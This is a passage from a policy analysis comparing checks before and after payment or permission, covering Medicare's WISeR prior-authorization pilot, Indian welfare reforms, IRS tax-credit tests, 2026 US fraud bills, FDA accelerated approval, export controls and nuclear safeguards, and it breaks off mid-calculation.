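The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on whether it comes before or after treatment. If an auditor wrongly rejects a hospital stay, the hospital loses money but the patient has already been treated, whereas a patient wrongly refused prior authorization may go without treatment. The ambulance study is an unusually favourable case for prior authorization because dialysis patients could often find another way to travel, while a patient refused a liver transplant has no substitute for it.

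Private insurers use prior authorization far more than Medicare traditionally has. In 2023, prior authorization applied to less than 1 per cent of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. The private insurers that provide Medicare Advantage coverage made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026).

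In 2026, insurers had to publish data on how often they refuse requests. According to a Bloomberg News analysis in the Los Angeles Times, *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026), five large companies denied more than 10 per cent of standard requests in most of their government-backed plans in 2025, and patients won about half of their appeals. The article describes a Kentucky teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer paid for extensive tests to see whether she could have a liver transplant, then repeatedly refused to cover the operation. She eventually won with the help of a company that uses AI to write appeals, and received a new liver in May.

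The success rate on appeal does not show what share of all refusals are wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, ten patients appeal and five win. At least five refusals were mistaken by the insurer's own standards. If the other 90 were like those ten, the total would be 50, but people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Yet some patients with strong cases don't know they can appeal, or are too ill to try.

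Insurers defend prior approval as a check on overtreatment, which by one estimate costs as much as $100 billion a year. Their trade association claims that they answer most requests within a day. But a delay can harm patients even if the request is approved. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) describes a review that found harm across a range of conditions. Most of the studies in the review were small and looked back at past cases, so they can show that delays harm some patients but not how often.

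Later audits also have problems with appeals. Medicare paused the hospital audits after hospitals complained, and its 2014 settlement offer meant giving up a large part of the money that contractors had reclaimed. A contractor lost its fee if the hospital won on appeal, which gave it some reason to be careful, but less when the hospital was unlikely to appeal. More than half of the reviews in 2011 found nothing wrong, so many hospitals had to hand over records for proper admissions.

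### The WISeR trial

In January 2026, CMS began testing prior authorization on a wider range of Medicare services. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, will run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections in the spine, implants that stimulate nerves, and skin substitutes. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports a government inspector general's warning that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years.

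In Medicare's WISeR prior authorization pilot, six technology companies review requests with AI tools, and a licensed clinician is supposed to make the final decision. Doctors may treat a patient without requesting approval first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it (National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026). WISeR excludes emergency care and treatments where a delay would put patients at substantial risk.

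The reviewers receive a share of what Medicare saves when they prevent care. CMS said it would penalise them for inappropriate decisions or too many appeals, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). The penalties may not remove the incentive to refuse, because when a patient gives up after a refusal, Medicare saves money whether or not he needed the treatment, and the number of appeals doesn't rise.

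The first results cover January to June 2026. Researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, using the previous two years as a baseline. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not require authorization, which makes it more likely that the rule caused the fall.

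Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Finding out would require data on what happened to the patients, which Eliason and colleagues had for dialysis. Six months is also a short time to judge a new system. Some patients may only have delayed their injections, in which case part of the fall would disappear.

The number of treatments also leaves out the delays and extra travel patients faced to get them. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had been driving two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every few months. In February, the clinic told him on arrival that he needed approval. He went back about a month later and had the injection, so he would count in the data as a treated patient, even though he had spent ten hours on the road in total.

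Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes an 83-year-old Seattle man who can barely walk 100 yards because of a narrowed spine. A reviewer denied one part of his treatment, and he said the denial blocked the whole procedure. Such cases don't show how often WISeR refuses needed care, but they suggest that not all of the early reduction in use should count as savings.

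Some of the trouble may come from haste, since CMS announced the programme only about six months before it began. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records about WISeR and obtained about 1,800 pages. According to TechTarget, the records show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct problems. The foundation said the requests cited late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors.

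In May, GAO ruled that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, and Senate Democrats tried to end the programme that summer but failed. CMS still plans to add more services to it.

Medicare is also starting to exempt doctors and clinics from prior authorization and pre-payment review if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90 per cent approved. This is a demanding standard, since reviewers in Texas initially approved 62 per cent of requests, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The exemption spares patients the wait, but a dishonest clinic could submit ten sound requests, earn the exemption and then bill for treatments that nobody needs. To prevent that, Medicare would have to keep auditing exempt clinics after it pays them.

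## What do early checks cost honest claimants, and how can the cost be cut?

Researchers can learn little about wrongful refusals from improper payment rates. But Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, and the US tax authority both introduced stricter checks in ways that let researchers estimate how many honest people lost benefits.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through licensed local shops. Some dealers keep part of the grain, record it as sold and resell it at the market price. To prevent this, the state of Jharkhand gave dealers machines that compare a buyer's fingerprint with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database. Households then had to link an Aadhaar number to their ration card and send someone whose fingerprint matched to collect the grain.

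The state introduced the machines in a random order across areas with about 15 million beneficiaries, so Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, could compare areas that had them with areas still waiting. On their own, the machines did not measurably reduce leakage, which is the gap between the grain the state supplied and the grain households received. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not already linked an identity number received about 10 per cent less.

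Dealers committed much of the theft, but checking a household member's fingerprint shows only that the right person came to the shop, not how much grain the dealer handed over. The state also kept sending dealers their full supply whatever the machines recorded.

In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to reduce dealers' grain deliveries. It calculated how much unsold grain each dealer should still have and sent him that much less. A dealer who normally received 100 sacks and should have had 40 left would get 60. If he had already resold the 40, he had only 60 sacks for customers who were owed 100. Leakage and the rations households received both fell sharply. The researchers estimated that lost rations made up between about a fifth and a third of the reduction in grain supplied.

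Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the series of reforms. They attribute much of the harm to how the state managed the change. It could have written off the missing stock or fined the dealers for it, and kept sending enough grain for everyone.

Critics led by the economist Jean Drèze argue in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Ideas for India) that the study produced no experimental evidence that leakage fell. They have a point, since the random comparison covers only the first stage, when leakage did not fall. The second-stage estimates of leakage and lost rations are weaker evidence because they rely on what changed when the state altered its supply rules. The best-supported finding is therefore that the fingerprint check, by itself, hurt some honest households and saved no measurable amount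 of grain.

### Proof before a tax credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) goes to low-paid US workers, and parents get much more than people without children. A child counts only if he or she lives with the claimant for more than half the year. According to GAO's *Earned Income Credit*, claimants generally receive the credit without a formal decision in advance on whether they qualify, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks some of them later.

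For tax years 2003 to 2005, the IRS (2008) tested an early check. It first used government databases to exclude claimants whose children probably lived with them. Each year it wrote to about 25,000 of the rest before they filed their returns, asking for proof of where the child lived. They could send official records, a letter or a signed statement from someone such as a landlord, teacher or member of the clergy. The IRS held back the credit until they proved that the child lived with them. A randomly chosen control group with similar characteristics did not have to send proof.

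In the first year, 44 per cent of the test group claimed the credit and proved that they qualified. Another 2 to 2.5 per cent qualified, but the new requirement deterred them from claiming. The IRS describes this number as relatively small, but it amounts to about one in 20 eligible families, because the test group also included people who did not qualify and people who would have stopped claiming anyway.

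The requirement did more harm in a community where the IRS tested it on everyone whose claim it could not confirm from its databases. Between one in 16 and one in 12 eligible families there gave up. A lawsuit against the test and the publicity around it may have made it harder to get documents from city agencies, so the result may not be typical.

These figures estimate how many honest families gave up, but exclude eligible families who claimed and failed the check. If a claimant did not prove where the child lived, the IRS presumed that the family did not qualify. Some of these claimants may have been eligible but had poor paperwork. The Postal Service returned 6 to 11 per cent of the initial letters as undeliverable, and examiners accepted only about half of the official records and letters that claimants sent.

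For the same reason, the estimated savings may be too high. In the tests that used the original selection method, the IRS estimated that it avoided paying about a third of the money people would otherwise have claimed, but that third includes any money it wrongly refused to families.

The checks also burdened families who passed. Surveys found that people in the test groups spent longer on their returns and took time off work more often than those in the control groups, although they did not spend more money. About two-thirds of respondents in both groups still thought people should prove they qualify before receiving the credit. The deterrent effect mostly faded in later years.

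After the second year, the IRS said it had no plans to require this proof from every claimant with children. The EITC still has a high rate of improper payments, the problem that prompted the test.

### Matching claims against existing records

A government can spare honest people a check by consulting records it already has. In the tax credit test, the IRS used birth records and child support cases to confirm some claims without contacting the claimant. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2023), an independent office within the IRS, found that health insurance data could confirm many more. If a child is on a parent's insurance, that suggests they live together. It isn't proof, but it might be enough that the IRS doesn't need to ask the parent for a letter from the school.

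Every unnecessary examination holds up an honest person's credit, so choosing cases with better data does less harm. In a second test, the IRS looked for married people who had claimed the credit as unmarried. When it chose cases using extra data of its own, 60 per cent of the claims it examined needed correcting. When it used commercial data, only 39 per cent did, slightly more than the 34 per cent under its existing method. The IRS suggests that its own data worked better because they were more up to date.

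The Treasury's Do Not Pay system is the government's general matching service. An agency submits a payee's details, and the Treasury compares them with records such as lists of people who have died, contractors barred from federal work and people with overdue federal debts. The Treasury reports any match, and the agency decides what to do.

The system can only check facts that someone has recorded, so it can't show where a child lives. It also lacks useful records because the law limits data sharing.

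One of these gaps, in death records, took years to fill. The Treasury's system lacked the Social Security Administration's full death file, which includes deaths reported by states. Congress granted access for three years from December 2023, and the Treasury reported preventing or recovering $31 million in a five-month pilot. The Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act made the access permanent in February 2026.

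The death file contains mistakes too. The Social Security Administration says that fewer than one in 300 of the roughly three million death reports it receives each year are wrong, but that could still mean thousands of living people. An automatic refusal would stop an income that they may have no other way to replace. If the agency called them first, they would only have to answer the phone and correct the mistake.

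### The 2026 bills on checks before payment

Two bills that passed the House of Representatives in June 2026 would make checks before payment a general rule. The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act*, numbered H.R. 8463. Before certifying a payment, an agency would have to confirm, among other things, that:

- the payee's name and the amount are correct
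- the payee has a valid tax or Social Security number, where one applies
- the payee is not dead, if death would make the payment improper
- the bank account is open and belongs to the payee or someone the payee has chosen.

Current law directs agencies to consult certain databases "as appropriate" before paying. H.R. 8463 would require them to screen everyone who receives or seeks federal money against all appropriate Do Not Pay data. It would also open Do Not Pay to states and local governments that run federally funded programmes, as long as they set up screening procedures. Agencies could ask the Treasury for exemptions, but would need a plan for doing without them.

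Most of these checks are quick and require nothing from an honest claimant unless the records disagree. In that case, the bill forbids officials to take adverse action against someone solely because of information from the system. It also requires them to verify eligibility independently before acting, but only "when necessary or appropriate" or when another law requires it, which leaves them considerable discretion.

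The second bill, the U.S. House's *Stopping Fraudulent Payments Act* (H.R. 8464), would require agencies to delay, divide or put conditions on a payment that has an elevated risk of fraud or of certain improper payments. The Treasury could also order an agency to do so based on a Do Not Pay result.

Under H.R. 8464, a Do Not Pay match is a warning sign that can justify a hold, while H.R. 8463 bars adverse action based on a match alone. A month's hold would harm a tenant whose rent is due on Friday, but it's unclear whether it would legally count as adverse action. Agencies could argue that it doesn't, because H.R. 8464 describes a hold as temporary and not as a final decision on eligibility.

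Its definition of a warning sign is also broad, and includes an unusual pattern of payments or an increase in their volume. A clinic that doubles its bills by inventing patients would meet that definition, but so would an honest clinic whose bills rose because it hired a second doctor.

Privacy groups opposed parts of the wider package of fraud bills. In FedScoop's *Fraud-focused bills passed by House follow ‘DOGE playbook,’ privacy experts warn*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that H.R. 8464 and another bill would expand the personal data in Do Not Pay without doing enough to prevent people from losing benefits by mistake. The House passed H.R. 8464 by 218 votes to 200, with only six Democrats in favour.

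H.R. 8463 passed the House on 8 June 2026, and the Senate received it the next day, according to LegiScan's *Comments* page for the bill. Newsroom America reported that the bill was listed in Senate floor business for 3 December, but a listing alone doesn't show that the Senate passed it. H.R. 8464 passed the House on 10 June and would take effect a year after becoming law, compared with 180 days for H.R. 8463.

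### Asking someone who has no reason to lie

Third-party reporting goes further than matching because the law can require someone other than the claimant to create the record. Employers tell tax authorities what they pay their staff, and banks report interest. If a worker leaves her salary off her tax return, the return contradicts a document the government already has.

Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested how much this matters in Denmark. The tax authority took a sample of about 40,000 taxpayers and thoroughly audited a random half without warning. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or others had reported, but substantial evasion on income only the taxpayer had reported. The following year, the authority sent randomly selected employees letters threatening audits. The letters raised self-reported income but had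 no effect on income that third parties reported.

Danes reported one kind of income honestly and the other dishonestly, and often the same person did both. They seem to comply largely because most of their income is hard to hide. Audits and demands for documents therefore add little where a reliable third party has already supplied the fact. A payer can spare claimants those checks and concentrate on the facts that only claimants can report.

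Third-party information helps with an early check only if it arrives in time. In another test, the IRS compared the incomes that EITC claimants reported with reports from employers and other payers. After it improved its selection of cases, 82 per cent of the claimants it pursued owed more tax or had claimed too much credit, and it assessed $518 million. But the reports took several months to process, so the IRS had already paid the refunds. An early check would have required much the same information, but sooner.

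Congress later moved both dates. Since 2017, employers have had to file their wage reports by 31 January, and the IRS cannot pay refunds that include the EITC before mid-February. Early filers who claim the credit wait a few weeks, but they don't have to ask an employer for a letter.

The third party must also have no reason to join in the lie. A large employer gains little by misreporting one worker's wages, but a man who employs his brother might agree to report lower wages and split the savings. Even accurate reports can be recorded under the wrong person. In the income test, some taxpayers said the wages the IRS had on record were not theirs, and someone else appeared to be using their identification numbers.

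Signed statements from landlords or teachers are weaker third-party evidence because the claimant chooses the witness. IRS examiners accepted about three-quarters of them, compared with half of the letters and official records. The IRS took this as a sign that the statements are reliable, but also noted that the special form had a line for each necessary fact. Acceptance shows that the form was complete, but examiners usually had no way of knowing whether it was true. Still, a form that asks for exactly what the examiner needs is an easy way to reduce wrongful refusals. It shifts some work onto the witnesses, and several schools and health-care providers had to supply more than 20 statements or letters.

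### Releasing money in stages

A payer that releases money gradually can start before it has checked everything, because it risks only the next instalment.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, studied a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Bihar, within a national programme that guarantees paid work to rural households. Village councils used to request money in advance through layers of local officials and account for it later. Under the reform, a council entered each worker's name and the wages owed into a central database, and received enough to cover those wages. The state introduced the reform in randomly chosen areas.

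Spending fell by 24 per cent, but household surveys found that the amount of work provided did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. The official records contained fewer fake households, and programme officials' personal wealth fell by 10 per cent. When India extended the reform nationwide, spending fell by a lasting 19 per cent.

Nobody visited the worksites before releasing the money. A council could still invent a worker, but it now had to name the worker, which it didn't have to do under the old system, and someone could look for that person later. The reform mainly made late checks easier, and it also reduced the money available to steal in the meantime.

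Payment delays increased, which hurt honest workers. They had already done the work, and many were poor enough to need the wages at once. The state might have avoided some of this delay at little risk by keeping a small advance in each village to cover the first weeks' wages.

The European Union pays in stages on a much larger scale. Its Recovery and Resilience Facility, a pandemic recovery fund of about €650 billion, pays member governments when they meet agreed milestones and targets, such as passing a law or renovating a set number of schools. The European Commission reviews evidence of these results before each payment, and the amount does not depend on what the government spent.

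This spares governments from justifying every invoice. But the European Court of Auditors (2023), in *Design of the Commission's control system for the RRF*, found that it leaves a gap in assurance. The Commission could confirm that a government had renovated the schools, but it relied on governments to check for themselves whether they had followed the rules on public contracts. The auditors have also criticised milestones that measure progress rather than results. If a milestone only requires signing a contract, the government can receive the instalment before the public has anything to use.

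Checking instalments protects only against the problem that the payer chose to measure. Bihar paid for recorded costs, so a council could record wages for work that achieved nothing. Under the EU's system, which pays for recorded results, a government can meet its targets with an overpriced contract awarded to a friend.

H.R. 8463 would apply a simpler version to newcomers. An organisation that receives at least $50,000 from a federal programme for the first time would have to report within 180 days on how it used the money. If it didn't, the agency would have to stop further payments from that programme. The charity with the $100,000 welding grant would get its first payment without an extra wait. But the report is also self-reported, and a stolen grant paid in one instalment would be gone before the report was due.

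### Checking only the risky claims

A payer can also check only the claims that seem likely to be false and pay the rest immediately. In the third year of its tax credit test, the IRS tried two ways of choosing whom to ask for proof. Under the original method, it selected everyone whose claim it couldn't confirm, while under a revised one, it selected people who looked more likely to be ineligible.

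| Result | Original method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants it would select nationwide | About 4 million | About 600,000 |
| Would have stopped claiming anyway | 26% | 30% |
| Eligible, and claimed | 42% | 26% |
| Eligible, but gave up because of the check | 0.5–3% | 0–3% |
| Ineligible, and gave up because of the check | 8–10.5% | 13–16% |
| Claimed, but did not prove eligibility | 21% | 28% |

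If applied nationwide, the original method would require about 1.7 to 1.8 million eligible families to prove their claims, and the revised method about 160,000 to 170,000. For every ten eligible families asked for proof, the original method would pick out about seven ineligible ones, and the revised method about 15.

But the revised method would miss most of the errors. About 2.2 million people a year were making errors about qualifying children. The original method would reach about half of them, and the revised one only about a tenth. Neither method both protected honest families and stopped most of the false claims.

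There is also little evidence that the revised method made an eligible family less likely to give up once the IRS had selected it. Between 0 and 3 per cent of those selected were eligible people who gave up. Because few of those selected were eligible, that could be as many as one eligible family in ten. Better selection clearly reduces the number of honest people who face a check, but it doesn't make the check easier for those who do.

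Minnesota chose which bills to screen by type of service. In October 2025 it brought in Optum, a health data company, to screen bills for 14 Medicaid services that the state considered vulnerable to fraud, including autism treatment and transport to medical appointments. Optum's software flags bills for reasons such as missing documents or unusually high billing, and state staff review those bills before paying them.

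The state warned that payments could take up to 90 days, and providers complained that delays left them struggling to pay their staff. A provider that bills $50,000 a month would need up to $150,000 in savings or credit to cover the wait. Small, honest firms may find this hardest, since a fraudster with few real employees has little payroll to meet.

Much of this burden comes from judging risk by the type of service. A transport company with a spotless ten-year record goes through the same screening as one that opened last month. A payer could instead use each provider's own history, as Medicare is starting to do by exempting doctors whose requests it usually approves. Either way, the payer needs to keep checking a few low-risk claims at random, or it won't notice when its definition of a risky claim is out of date.

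### Time limits, partial payment and appeals

A payer will stop some honest claims however well it selects them, and the harm depends on the procedure that follows. To protect payees, H.R. 8464 would require the agency to base a hold on objective, documented evidence and apply it only to the risky part of the payment. Within two days, the agency would have to tell the payee about the hold, the reason for it and the review process. The payee could then correct mistakes or supply more information.

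If the agency clears the payment, it must pay within 30 days of deciding on the hold or seven days of the payee's challenge, whichever comes first. But the bill sets no payment deadline for an agency that hasn't made up its mind. It limits the hold to the minimum period necessary, and the agency itself decides how long that is. A stronger rule would release the money automatically after 30 days unless the agency had found specific evidence against the claim. The agency could still audit the claim later. The bill would also let agencies waive any of the protections, including the notice, if investigators said that they would jeopardise a case.

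Partial payment is probably the most valuable protection for an established business. The bill would have agencies pay the routine amount, as far as practical, and hold only what is unusual. If a clinic that normally bills $20,000 a month suddenly bills $50,000, it would receive $20,000 at once and could pay its nurses while the government holds the $30,000 it doubts.

This helps new claimants much less, because they have no payment history to show what is routine. A payer could make them a small provisional payment while it finishes its checks, as states could have done with pandemic unemployment benefits. When a fingerprint match failed in Jharkhand, the shop could have given the family that month's ration and asked an official to visit before the next one was due. Giving a month's grain to a family that doesn't qualify does much less harm than denying it to one that does.

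Appeals protect only people who use them. In the tax credit test, the IRS gave people several chances to send better documents, and 90 days to respond to its final notice before it imposed a decision. But the IRS reports that a large share of people selected for ordinary EITC audits never reply and lose the credit by default. Some know they don't qualify, but others may have moved or failed to understand the letter.

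H.R. 8464 would require the Treasury to report each year what percentage of the payments it stopped were later paid, including after successful challenges. If most were later paid, the Treasury's warning signs would be flagging mainly honest people. The report would not show how many honest people gave up. To estimate that number, an agency could phone or visit a random sample of claimants who never replied and work out how many had qualified.

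## When do regulators check before they give permission?

Regulators check many facts only after they give permission, even though withdrawing it often can't undo the harm. Some of those facts would take years to establish. The table shows how this works for medicines and exports in the United States, imported goods in Norway and nuclear material worldwide.

| Regime | Claim | Checked before permission | Left until later |
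|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval of a medicine | The drug is safe and helps patients | Trial results on both | Rare or slow side effects |
| Accelerated approval of a medicine | The drug is safe and will probably help patients | Trial results on an early sign of benefit | Whether patients really benefit |
| Export licence | A named buyer will use the goods for a stated purpose | The application and, occasionally, the buyer's premises | Where the goods went and who uses them |
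| Goods imported into Norway | They comply with the rules on hazardous substances | Usually nothing | Everything |
| Nuclear material | All of it is in peaceful use | The design of the plant | How much material there is, and where |

### Medicines approved before the proof

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. For ordinary approval, the company runs its own trials, which usually test whether patients who take the drug live longer, feel better or recover more often. The FDA independently checks the results by analysing the data and inspecting some of the places that produced them.

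Some patients would die before such trials finished, so since 1992 the FDA has also granted *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases, based on a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit", as *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* explains. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, which doctors can see on a scan within months. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit, while doctors prescribe the drug.

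Between 1992 and 2022, the FDA granted accelerated approval for 166 uses of 113 cancer drugs, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. By August 2024, 102 of these had converted to full approval, 30 had ended in withdrawal and 34 were still open. So about 23 per cent of the approvals with a final outcome had ended in withdrawal. Withdrawal usually means that nobody could confirm the benefit, though it doesn't prove that the drug never helped anyone.

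Half of the withdrawals came more than 3.8 years after approval, and a quarter took longer than 7.9 years. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* examined drugs that the FDA had approved for five cancers and that were later withdrawn for those uses. Between approval and withdrawal, 26 per cent of the treatments that patients started included one of these drugs. The share fell from 36 per cent before the disappointing trial results came out to 16 per cent afterwards, so many doctors reacted to the results before the approval ended.

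Accelerated approval also made drugs for diseases other than cancer available about 4.5 years sooner, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. About three-quarters of the 57 uses in that study later received full approval. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet FDA's requirements, and one use stayed approved for more than 11 years before it was withdrawn for lack of evidence that the drug worked. Requiring full proof first would have kept unconfirmed drugs from patients, but it would also have delayed the good ones by years.

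### Why Congress wanted trials to start sooner

A confirmatory trial protects patients only if it is finished. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 US cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation, 18 of them past their deadline. An earlier review by the health department's inspector general covered 278 accelerated approvals, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. Medical Economics reported that four companies were more than five years past the original completion dates for their trials.

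Some delays have innocent causes, such as a change in the drug's owner or in the standard treatment the trial compares it with. But a company that is already selling a drug has less reason to hurry, especially if it suspects the trial will fail. It may also struggle to recruit patients, because they can get the drug from their own doctor without risking a placebo. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied the timing of confirmatory trials, wrote that "drug manufacturers face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive.

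In 2022 Congress gave FDA more power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA can't know the trial's result in advance, but it can confirm that the trial exists and is recruiting patients. A company facing this requirement also has more reason to start promptly, because it can't sell the drug until the trial is under way.

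The law doesn't remove the wait. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel to Consider Strategies for Timely Completion*, FDA has said that an appropriate target for cancer drugs would ideally be no later than two to four years after approval. The law also doesn't guarantee that FDA will judge the early evidence well. A later review by the HHS inspector general, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, found problems with three of 24 approvals. FDA had granted all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers, and two of the drugs are now off the market.

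### Checking where exports end up

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. An exporter states who will receive the goods and how the recipient will use them. Officials review the application on paper. The review took an average of 62 days in 2025.

Regulators can also send someone to visit the buyer, either before granting the licence (a *pre-license check*) or after the goods arrive (a *post-shipment verification*). Suppose a company in Singapore says it will install 1,000 servers in its own data centre. An officer who visits before the sale can confirm that the company is real and that the building has enough power. An officer can count the servers only by visiting after they arrive, and the company could still move them the following week.

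The Bureau of Industry and Security does almost all of its checks after shipment. It completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, 54 before licensing and 1,786 after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every check before licensing.

Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. There were only 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is about 135 checks per officer in a year. The bureau's head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that by July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65.

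The Bureau of Industry and Security checks few export shipments in person. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers exports to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024. The bureau selected 642 of more than 9.3 million shipments for a later check, or about one in 14,600. The problem is smaller than that ratio suggests, because most exports are harmless or outside the bureau's authority. However, officers never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, and another 76 stayed open past the bureau's own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of future licences.

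A separate audit, Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), looked at 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 and could not complete another 94, for example because the buyer had disappeared or refused to cooperate. The bureau cites the combined rate of almost 20 per cent as evidence that its checks work. The checks clearly find problems, but officials had picked suspicious shipments, so the rate doesn't measure how common diversion is. The audit also found that one specialist chose shipments from the past year while another went back as far as five years. A visit five years after delivery may establish who broke the law, but officials are unlikely to recover the goods.

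### Diverted AI chips

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China. The servers came from the American manufacturer Super Micro, whose co-founder was among the defendants. According to the bureau's annual report, the indictment alleges that the goods went through front companies in Southeast Asia. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

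Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, says the diversion found so far is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Even if that is true, one alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion, a large sum for a system that depends on a few dozen officials to visit buyers.

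Fines may deter established manufacturers. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is more. If an exporter made $200,000 on an illegal $1 million sale, a one-in-ten chance of a $2 million fine would, on average, wipe out the profit. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that David Peters, the bureau's head of enforcement, says the penalties are too low to deter offenders. Higher fines would not deter a front company that closes after one deal.

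The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. Company statements would add little against a dishonest buyer because they are self-reported. According to Infobae, MIT Technology Review considers signals the hardest option to evade and reports that a Washington research centre found them the cheapest.

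Accounts conflict on whether signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

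In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

### What firms admit and what inspectors find

If officials can't visit every company, they could ask companies to inspect themselves. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, tested how far a regulator can trust what the companies report. Norway's environment agency was worried about hazardous substances in goods from Asia, such as toys, electronics and building products. It had a list of about 2,000 importers but had hardly checked them before 2007.

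The agency chose firms at random for one of two kinds of audit. In an on-site audit, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its products, its waste and its knowledge of the rules. In a self-audit, the firm filled in the same form and posted it back. Agency staff then read each form and recorded whether it revealed a violation. Between 2008 and 2010 they collected 114 on-site audits and 420 self-audits.

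Officials found violations at 54 per cent of the firms they visited, but only 30 per cent of the self-audits revealed any. Because the agency had assigned the audits at random, the two groups should have had about the same share of violators. Self-audits therefore missed roughly four in nine of the firms that officials would have caught. Some firms may have lied, while others may not have understood the rules well enough to notice they were breaking them.

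The agency also sent some firms a letter warning that it would carry out more audits, but the letter had no detectable effect. Among the firms audited later, 41 per cent of those that received the letter were in violation, compared with 33 per cent of those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Telle suggests that firms weren't afraid of being caught because the agency normally responds to a first violation with a warning. Under the deterrence condition, more audits don't deter violations if the penalty is close to zero.

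An actual audit did change behaviour. Among firms not audited the year before, 41 per cent were in violation. The rate was 28 percentage points lower after an on-site audit and 12 points lower after a self-audit. The self-audit may have helped because filling in the form teaches a firm the rules. But the improvement came after the firm had already imported and sold its goods, and complying the next year doesn't remove toxic toys that children already have.

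### Declaring nuclear material

A false claim about nuclear material could hide the making of a bomb. Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Countries that supply nuclear fuel and equipment generally require IAEA inspections as a condition of the sale, though the agency itself doesn't license reactors.

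The country tells the agency how a plant is designed before nuclear material arrives, so inspectors can compare the building with the plans. It then declares how much material it holds and reports later changes. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records, and count, weigh and sample the material. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

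They needn't measure every container. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, allowing for losses in making it. Suppose a store holds 100 containers of 2 kilograms each. Anyone who wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty at least four. If inspectors choose 44 containers at random, the chance that they miss all four is:

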